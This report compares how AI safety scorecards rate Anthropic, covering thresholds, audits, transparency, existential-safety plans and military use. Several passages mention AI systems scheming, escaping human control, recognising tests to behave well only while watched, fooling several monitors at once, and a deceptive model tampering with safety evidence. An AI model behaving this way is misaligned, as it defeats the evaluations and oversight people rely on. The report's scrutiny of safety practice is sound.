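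The capability thresholds scored better. Anthropic got 50% for describing them in words, the joint highest mark. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for AI research and development. The lower CBRN threshold is described above, and a model reaches the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. For AI research, the lower threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The scorers wanted separate thresholds for different kinds of attack, since CBRN covers four types of weapon.

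It got only 25% for putting numbers on them. The one clearly numerical threshold is the higher one for AI research, which concerns a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A model reaches it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it used to grow in two. Anthropic estimated that the average growth between 2018 and 2024 was about 35 times per year, so two years of growth in one would be

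35² = 1,225,

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000 times. The scorers called this quite precise, but pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it would measure it.

Anthropic's policy set almost no numerical targets for safeguards, and SaferAI scored it 10% on them for both security and protection against misuse. In security, the closest it came to one was an estimate that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security or related matters. This measures effort, and a company could meet it and still have its model weights stolen. On misuse, Anthropic wrote that its systems might need to catch a high proportion of harmful requests, but gave no percentage. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets on misuse.

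### Risks that Anthropic left out

Anthropic scored 0% for identifying unknown risks before releasing a model, because the scorers found no mention in the RSP of open-ended red-teaming by its own staff or by outsiders. Internal and external red-teaming are separate criteria, worth 5 points together, and no company scored more than 10% on either. For finding new risks after a release, Anthropic scored 0% for having a process and 10% for being able to act on what it found. By contrast, Meta's framework allows for "entirely novel risk domains", and OpenAI's first framework included a team to look for them, which it later dropped.

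Anthropic also lost marks for not fully covering known risks. Its policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research but listed cyberattacks only as a capability to investigate further. It left out persuasion, meaning AI that could manipulate people, because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". The scorers replied that a poor understanding of a risk is a reason to study it more, and gave Anthropic 25% for how well it justified its exclusions. They also found no explanation of why Anthropic had not treated loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, as a separate risk area.

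Anthropic did plan for misaligned models elsewhere in the policy. Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. SaferAI counted this under risk treatment, where it gave Anthropic 25% for its plans. Anthropic had promised to write the case but had not explained what evidence would make it convincing, or how it would get that evidence in time.

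### Safeguards for ASL-4

Version 2.2 had capability thresholds above ASL-3, but Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguard standards to go with them. The policy described the ASL-2 safeguards in detail. For ASL-3, it mostly set out what the safeguards should achieve, such as making Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights.

SaferAI gave several criteria only 50% because of the missing standards. These included the criteria for describing security and misuse safeguard thresholds in words, because SaferAI wants a safeguard threshold for every capability threshold. SaferAI also lowered marks because the policy lacked detail on ASL-3. It thought specifying those measures was especially important because Anthropic already had models that needed them.

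Amazon gave more detail about its security measures than Anthropic and scored 74% for them, compared with Anthropic's 40%. It filled nearly three pages with specifics such as the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic also scored 40% for protection against misuse, but that was the joint highest score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow established security methods from other fields but have no such tradition to draw on for preventing AI misuse.

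Anthropic wrote that it left ASL-4 open because AI was changing too quickly to know what measures would suit models far beyond the current ones. But a company that waits may end up choosing its safeguards when it already has a powerful model and wants to release it.

### The marginal-risk clause

A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in this case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

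SaferAI counted this clause against Anthropic on the criterion for linking the two kinds of threshold, where Anthropic scored 10%. To score well, a company has to show that its safeguards would keep the risk within its tolerance, and it must not judge those safeguards by what other companies accept.

Stelling and colleagues say such clauses could weaken standards across the industry. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can point to it and lower theirs, even though the total risk has gone up. But they also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues think companies may need some way to coordinate.

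The clause probably had little effect on Anthropic's overall score. The criterion is worth 3.25 points, of which Anthropic got about 0.3. OpenAI had a similar clause and got 25% on the criterion, and Google DeepMind got 50% although its framework also allows comparisons with competitors. The scorers' main complaint was that Anthropic had offered little reason to believe its safeguards would be enough even if it never used the clause. For example, it had decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, without using a risk model to show why that was acceptable.

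The pause commitment scored 50%, the joint highest mark. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models until its ASL-3 security was ready, and to withdraw a released model as a last resort. The commitment lost marks because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures instead, and the policy did not specify in advance what those measures would be. It also did not define the level of risk at which temporary measures would no longer be enough and development would have to stop.

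## Does Anthropic come first on other scorecards too?

Anthropic comes first on some other scorecards, but not all. It led AI Lab Watch in 2025 and had the best score in a 2023 review of company policies before the British government's AI summit. It came second in a study of whether companies had kept promises to the White House, and fourth in the latest edition of a transparency index from Stanford.

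### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman originally wanted AI Lab Watch to attract public attention. By the time he launched it in April 2024, he had concluded that it wouldn't, and he told readers he was mainly looking for feedback on whether to continue. One reader pointed out that the site made OpenAI and Anthropic look like the least bad companies. Others thought Google had better security than either. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but said it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information.

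Stein-Perlman was also sceptical of promises. When a reader wanted OpenAI to get credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to a safety team, he answered that the pledge covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which could be very little by 2027.

The scorecard that replaced this one in May 2025 covers seven companies. It has seven categories, which Stein-Perlman weighted by their importance for safety and by how much the criteria reveal. These were the scores of the top three companies on 13 July 2025:

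| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
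| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta came fourth with 5%, and xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 3% or less.

Anthropic's total is

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27.5.

Risk assessment and safety research account for 21.4 of those points, more than three quarters of the total. For risk assessment, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, run uplift experiments and prepare to check how models will behave when the stakes are high. For research, he wanted them to study extreme risks, publish the results for other companies to use, and give outside researchers mentoring and deeper access to models.

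Scheming, misuse and security together carry 45% of the weight, and Anthropic earned about 2.4 of those 45 points. The security standard is that by the time AI greatly speeds up research and development, a company should be able to protect its model weights and code even from a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable hacking organisations. No company scored above 5% for preparing to do this.

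Google DeepMind beat Anthropic in the scheming, security and planning categories. Its largest lead was in planning, where Stein-Perlman looked for companies that had thought about what to do if dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be difficult. But planning has the smallest weight of any category.

The choice of weights does not explain Anthropic's first place, however. Anthropic would still lead Google DeepMind, by 25.6% to 20.1%, if all seven categories counted equally. For Google DeepMind to catch up, Stein-Perlman would have had to move about 24 of risk assessment's 27 points of weight to planning.

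The scores had changed little when Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025. Anthropic had risen to 70% for research, 14% for misuse and 4% for scheming, and was still at 3% for security. With the July weights and the July scores for the other categories, its total would have been about 28%.

The scores are less precise than these decimals suggest. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 version, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. He replied that they were "much better than nothing" and conveyed a lot of information that a more cautious presentation would lose. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 100% would mean, which is a fair question because the percentages rest on one person's list.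 Anthropic's lead over Meta is too large for Stein-Perlman's choices to matter much, but its 6-point lead over Google DeepMind is less secure.

### The 2023 review of company policies

Stein-Perlman had already helped to score Anthropic in a 2023 review, where its result was much higher. He was one of the 15 researchers behind that review, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Companies got 2 points for each of the 42 British recommendations they clearly met, 1 for each they might have met and 0 for each they did not meet, for a maximum of 84.

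Anthropic came first with 82%, a B on the review's scale. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Anthropic led the two runners-up by about 6 points out of 84, the value of three practices.

The RSP probably accounts for much of that lead. One of the government's nine categories was responsible capability scaling, and only Anthropic had published such a policy by then. This category accounted for most of the points that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI each lost. Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy, OpenAI had not published its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. Anthropic's advantage could not last once rivals published their own policies.

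Anthropic lost most of its points on data. The government wanted companies to collect training data responsibly, audit it and reduce the risks in it. Anthropic seems to have thought the question was only about data from its users, so it said nothing about these practices. The reviewers also wanted Anthropic to share more information with governments and outside auditors.

The review's summary says that no company was "meeting more than 82% of best practices", but this overstates what the score shows. Practices that the reviewers were unsure about earned half marks, so a company could reach 82% with many such practices. The reviewers also did not check whether the companies followed their policies.

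Some of the recommendations were easy to meet. All six companies met the one to conduct safety research, which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too broadly. On AI Lab Watch, research scores ranged from 68% for Anthropic to 0% for xAI. Stein-Perlman worked on both assessments, so Anthropic's drop from 82% to 27% is due far more to the difference between the British government's recommendations and his own list than to any decline at the company.

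### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on their models, study risks to society and use AI to address major problems such as climate change.

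*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each one, the researchers looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24 (80.0%) and Google 23 (76.7%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

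OpenAI's lead over Anthropic therefore comes from a single indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about seven per company, before the whole team resolved the differences. A slightly different reading of the evidence could easily have put Anthropic level with OpenAI or ahead.

Anthropic did well on testing and security. It and OpenAI were the only companies whose red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the commitments, from biological weapons to societal harms. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Anthropic was the only company of the 16 with evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model.

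Anthropic also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which it did not need to do because Claude produced only text. Fourteen companies got full marks for this, many of them for the same reason. The four labelling indicators account for 4 of Anthropic's 24 points. Leaving them out for everyone would lower Anthropic to 20 out of 26 (77%) and OpenAI to 21 out of 26 (81%), so OpenAI would still score higher.

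Anthropic missed one of the three indicators on protecting model weights. It also missed the one on empowering trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection met, and the one on helping citizens understand AI, which no company met.

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 67% for protecting model weights, the joint highest score, while Stein-Perlman gave it 3% for security. Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company had published enough evidence that a practice existed, such as limits on which staff can reach the weights. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be prepared for attacks by the most capable states. The two scores are compatible because a company can have all the ordinary protections and still be far from ready for such attacks.

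Wang and colleagues were also generous in crediting companies for constructive steps even if they did something else that worked against the same promise. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But a company that kept a promise without public evidence got no credit, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Anthropic's 80% is best read as the share of its promises for which it could show some relevant public evidence.

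### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models. It scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and for what.

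Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions. Anthropic has never led, and it has never reached the top three:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Anthropic | Anthropic's rank | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | 6th | Meta (54) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51 | 10th | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (85) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 46 | 4th | IBM (95) |

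Score changes between editions are weak evidence of whether Anthropic became more open. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously undisclosed information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Anthropic's score rose by 15 points, less than the average increase.

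The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was harder to score well on. It kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and revised the rest. For example, a company used to get a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

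Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents, with help from an AI agent they had built on Anthropic's Claude 4. They checked the agent's findings by hand and sent Anthropic the initial scores for comment. Companies that wrote their own reports generally scored considerably higher, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had submitted one. It still beat Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all of which submitted reports.

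Anthropic rose from fourth to second among the six companies included in all three editions. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, lists AI21 Labs fourth and Anthropic fifth in 2023, but Anthropic should be fourth and AI21 Labs fifth, since AI21 Labs scored only 25 that year.

Anthropic's marks in 2025 were very uneven. It met all of the index's criteria for disclosing how its models should behave, what users may do with them and how to reduce risks in products built on them. It scored 80% for disclosure about the safeguards in its models, tying with IBM and OpenAI for the highest score. It was one of only four companies that tested a model for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues also call Anthropic a leader in disclosing how people use its models, because it has published analyses of a million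 conversations with Claude and of the economic tasks people use Claude for.

But Anthropic got at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model. It scored zero on the size and content of its training data, on computing power and on environmental impact. IBM got all 34, so this category accounts for at least 31 points of the 49-point gap between the two companies.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows why Anthropic lost so many of these points. The company told the researchers that it withheld much of the information because it was proprietary, to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. It added that disclosing the sources of data it licenses from others "does not necessarily make the development more responsible".

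Anthropic sometimes got no credit even though it had published some of the relevant information. It had published standards for the wellbeing of the people who help create its training data, but not what they earn, so it got no point for its labour practices. It had also published instructions for such workers in earlier research, but the researchers scoring the company gave no credit for this because they could not tell whether Anthropic still used those instructions.

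Anthropic's argument about responsibility is somewhat persuasive if the question is whether the company will prevent a catastrophe. Knowing how much water a company used to train a model, or which publisher licensed text to it, is almost no use in judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon. These disclosures matter for other reasons, such as copyright, working conditions and the environment. But some of the missing information is relevant to safety. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's capabilities, which makes it harder for outsiders to know how much to trust the results.

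The Stanford index also rates Anthropic's openness differently from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gave the company a B+ for information sharing in July 2026. The Stanford index gives more points for openness about training data than about risk evaluations, while the AI Safety Index focuses on openness about risks. A company that is open about its safety tests but secretive about its data will therefore do better on the AI Safety Index.

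### Refusals by models

The newest assessment tests models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index covers 56 models and measures how reliably each one refuses harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. It scores each model separately, so it has no score or rank for Anthropic as a company.

Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. It combines the share of harmful requests each model refuses with the share of harmless requests the model answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, including attacks on computer systems, child abuse, self-harm and help with weapons of mass destruction.

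Four of its five tests come from public evaluations. Artificial Analysis created the fifth, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when someone uses common tricks to get around its safeguards.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models such as Claude through the developer's own service, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without separate systems for filtering dangerous content. Claude's results can therefore reflect both its training and any filters Anthropic has placed around it. The comparison is realistic because a person who downloads a model can run it without filters. But it measures how safe each model is to make available in its usual form, so a low score for an open-weight model does not prove that its developer trained it less carefully.

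The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, because the right answer in those areas often depends on judgment or context. It also doesn't test for scheming or assess how a company decides whether to release a model. Even if Claude got a perfect score, readers would learn little about most of what Stein-Perlman and SaferAI grade.

### Where Anthropic does best

| Assessment | What it grades | Anthropic's score | Anthropic's rank | Leader |
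|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Written commitments, practices and model behaviour | C+ (2.66) | 1st of 9 | Anthropic |
| SaferAI ratings, 2025 | Written safety frameworks | 34% | 1st of 12 | Anthropic |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Mainly practices that reduce extreme risks | 27% | 1st of 7 | Anthropic |
| UK summit review, 2023 (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | Stated policies against 42 British recommendations | 82% | 1st of 6 | Anthropic |
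| White House commitments, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Public evidence that companies kept their promises | 80% | 2nd of 16 | OpenAI (83%) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Disclosure about models | 46 out of 100 | 4th of 13 | IBM (95) |
| Safety Index, December 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Refusals by individual models | No company score | No company rank | No company ranking |

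Anthropic tends to top scorecards that focus on severe risks from advanced AI, especially those that reward a detailed safety policy, tests for dangerous capabilities and published safety research. It does less well on scorecards where disclosing data sources or energy use counts as much as disclosing safety test results. The White House study falls between these two kinds, with indicators on both dangerous capabilities and broader matters such as public education, and Anthropic came within one indicator of first place.

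Anthropic's rank also depends on which companies are scored. The three companies that scored higher on transparency in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to businesses. Neither the AI Safety Index nor AI Lab Watch includes any of the three. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and Anthropic ranks first among them in both. It did not lead this group on transparency in 2024, when Meta and Mistral both scored higher.

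## Why has Anthropic never scored above C+?

Anthropic's overall grade in the AI Safety Index has stayed at a C+ mainly because of existential safety, where it got a D in both 2025 editions and a D+ in July 2026. A lower grade for risk assessment also kept it from a B- in July 2026. Reviewers also criticised its vague thresholds and its military work, but these probably mattered less, since Anthropic got a B- in both domains where they count.

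### Existential safety

In this domain, reviewers look at a company's published strategy for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

The Future of Life Institute sets a very high standard for the strategy. It wants a company to have:

- a technical plan that is highly likely to solve the problems of aligning and controlling such systems very soon
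- a way to detect misaligned systems and stop them from escaping human control
- clear criteria for halting development or deployment
- a roadmap to security that could withstand terrorists and well-resourced states
- a plan for governing superintelligence, including how to stop insiders from using it to seize political power

It also looks for a quantitative safety plan, which would put a limit on the probability that control or alignment fails. It found none at any of the nine companies.

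The Institute's staff found relevant research and planning at Anthropic, but no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment. In 2023 Anthropic described three possible futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, and listed six lines of research. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". The same year Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed relying on continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms. These documents explain what Anthropic wants to study and build, but are less clear about what it would do if the research failed or came too late.

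One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. The two criticisms are related because a company that moves faster needs a better plan. The Institute's staff wrote that Anthropic had arguably become the leading driver of the race to superintelligence.

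Anthropic has promised that once its models can automate research in key areas, it will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But it lists stricter controls, such as enforcing its usage policy against employees up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry. It also acknowledges that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence. OpenAI, by comparison, has described a monitoring system that already runs across its standard internal coding agents.

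Research is Anthropic's main strength in this domain. The Institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, compared with 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. According to the Institute, these three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

Part of Anthropic's low grade reflects an unsolved scientific problem. No company can publish a plan that is highly likely to solve alignment soon if nobody knows how to solve it. But Anthropic could make progress toward the standard now by deciding when it would halt development or which controls would apply to its own executives.

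### The grade without existential safety

Anthropic's six domain scores for July 2026 add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. Only the letter for existential safety is public, and a D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7. The average of the other five domains is therefore between

(15.96 − 1.7) / 5 = 2.85

and

(15.96 − 1.3) / 5 = 2.93,

which is a B-. The same calculation for the earlier editions gives:

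| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grade | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| Without existential safety | C (2.24) | B- (2.97) | B- (2.96) | B- (2.85–2.93) |

Anthropic's low grade in existential safety kept its overall grade at a C+ instead of a B- in each of the last three editions. That grade doesn't explain the C in 2024, when Anthropic did almost as badly on safety frameworks and transparency. Anthropic would also be far from an A without the existential safety domain, since its average in the other domains has never reached a B.

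Leaving out the domain would also raise OpenAI's July 2026 score from 2.28 to between 2.40 and 2.48, and its grade from C to C+.

### Detection and prevention

One reviewer argued at length that companies should not use interpretability as their main technical safety strategy. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, rather than only observing what it does. The reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", that solving "most" problems is not enough, and that studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it.

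The case for interpretability is that a company can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly afterwards, so testing behaviour may not be enough. If researchers could find a hidden goal inside the model, the company could retrain it or decide not to release it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reported some progress, including drawing out models' secret goals and suppressing their awareness of their situation, but its understanding of the models is still very incomplete.

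Overlapping checks partly answer the objection about "most" problems. Suppose two checks work differently and each catches 90% of dangerous faults. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults get past both. But if both miss the same faults, 10% still get through, and a model that is good at hiding its goals might well fool several checks at once.

The point about circumstances is harder to answer, because a model that faithfully follows a malicious user's instructions may have nothing unusual inside it to find. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified those affected, but it said a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

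Anthropic also works on prevention. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers, among the industry's constructive efforts. The institute recommends that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection, which doesn't require giving up interpretability. Detection can also lead to prevention if a company has to act on what it finds, but Anthropic made that less likely by dropping its pause commitment.

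### Capability tests and uplift trials

Anthropic's score for risk assessment fell by at least 0.48 points between December 2025 and July 2026, which lowered its overall score by at least 0.08 points (0.48 / 6). Without that drop, Anthropic would have scored at least 2.74 overall and received a B-. Stricter grading may explain part of the drop.

For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but considered it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions.

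Anthropic tested extensively whether Opus 4.7 could help with biological and chemical weapons. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also gave it long virology tasks, tested whether it could get around the screening of DNA orders, and measured its skill at designing biological sequences. The experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak at tasks that needed new approaches. Some of its plans lacked detail, and it was overconfident that they would work.

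Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed the threshold for helping to make known weapons, so it applied at least its ASL-3 protections. It concluded that the model had not passed the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

Anthropic did not run a human uplift trial on Opus 4.7. Such a trial can show whether people get further with the model's help, not just whether experts think its answers look useful. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had already listed the lack of a new trial as a sign of deterioration.

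Anthropic had run two uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. One tested whether AI could act as an expert, creative biologist. In the other, PhD-level experts tried to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The results are still useful for judging Opus 4.7 to the extent that the two models have similar abilities.

The missing trial probably made little difference to the safeguards against known weapons, which Anthropic applied anyway. It matters more for the claim that Opus 4.7 was below the higher threshold. Anthropic had tests and expert opinions to support that claim, but no measurement of how much the model improved people's work.

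None of the nine companies ran an uplift trial on the flagship model that the Institute assessed, so the gap doesn't put Anthropic behind its competitors. But one reviewer called it "a big threat vector", and it can still lower Anthropic's grade because reviewers are supposed to judge each company against an absolute standard.

Anthropic's assessment of whether the model could do AI research also relied partly on judgment. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress, and its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The officer based this judgment on talking with employees and observing their work.

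### Outside testing and audits

The grading scale for risk assessment places a company with "little external input" around a C and requires independent review for an A. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The Institute found no company that had commissioned independent experts to check whether its own tests on its flagship model were accurate and correctly interpreted.

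OpenAI took the lead in this domain partly because it worked with more outside testers. The two companies differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Named outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular |
| Subjects | Hacking and misalignment | Hacking, biology and scheming |
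| Longest continuous access | Not specified | Between two and three weeks |
| Financial ties to testers | Not specified | None with the two government institutes |

OpenAI's testers were not fully independent either. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and they need its approval to publish findings from pre-release tests. OpenAI's testing was broader than Anthropic's, but it came too late to catch problems before staff began using the model widely. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers finished only after that use had begun.

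Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous questions. But the programme is private, and participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, so it does little to help the public check Anthropic's claims.

The nonprofit METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, so the criticism that Anthropic lacks independent audits needs some qualification. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review.

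METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic's report cited an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that accurate estimates are difficult to get from surveys like this.

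METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might substantially speed up AI research before then. That could also be dangerous, because safety work might have less time to keep up.

If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It recommended larger and better surveys and other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. METR also wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

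METR's review was real outside scrutiny, since METR saw private material and publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. But it covered one kind of risk and an earlier model, so it was not an audit of the tests on Opus 4.7. It also supports the reviewers' case for audits, because METR found an error and a weak argument in a report by the company that ranks first on safety.

Regulation may lead to more audits. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the company has met the law's requirements for safety frameworks, and the company will have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

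### Thresholds without numbers

Both of the latest editions recommend that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to specific risks. SaferAI made a similar complaint about the company's earlier policy. The reviewers worry that outsiders can't tell what evidence would make a company strengthen its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also argues that measurable thresholds stop companies from improvising under pressure.

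Anthropic does use some numbers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from the RSP, which covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. These figures define how severe the harm must be, but Anthropic mostly uses descriptions to define how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. In cybersecurity, for example, it distinguishes models that give meaningful assistance from those that can carry out complete operations on their own.

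Anthropic could not say confidently, for example, whether Opus 4.7 had passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have the same doubt and decide not to apply them, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had broken its policy.

Numerical thresholds don't guarantee better safety, however. xAI set them but got a D for its framework, partly because nobody has clear authority to act when a model crosses one. Reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

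A numerical threshold also needs a good test. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one set of hacking tests, and Anthropic says the newest models score near the maximum on tests of this type. A threshold based on such a test would soon stop distinguishing dangerous models from less dangerous ones. In biology, written questions may not measure the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

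Uplift trials could provide better numbers. For example, a company could promise stronger safeguards if novices using its model completed a safe laboratory task twice as often as novices using only the internet. The company would still need to justify choosing "twice", but outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

### Military use

The Future of Life Institute added military use in July 2026 as one of nine indicators under Current Harms. If reviewers had weighted all nine equally, a grade one full letter lower on military use would have reduced Anthropic's overall score by only 1/54 of a point, or about 0.02.

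Anthropic began offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024, through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The relationship broke down in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, insisting on two limits: no mass surveillance of people within the United States and no fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI-assisted surveillance and current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human judgment. He did not object to military work in general. Anthropic says the government, not private companies, should make military decisions.

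In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, calling the move illegal retaliation. The Future of Life Institute also cites an April Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos Preview despite the designation.

The most serious allegation concerns Claude's possible role in a strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's refusal. The Future of Life Institute says Washington Post reporting suggested Claude may have been involved in the targeting through Maven, a Palantir military system. The institute gives a death toll of 175 to 180, mostly girls aged 7 to 12, and elsewhere cites a report of about 120 children killed.

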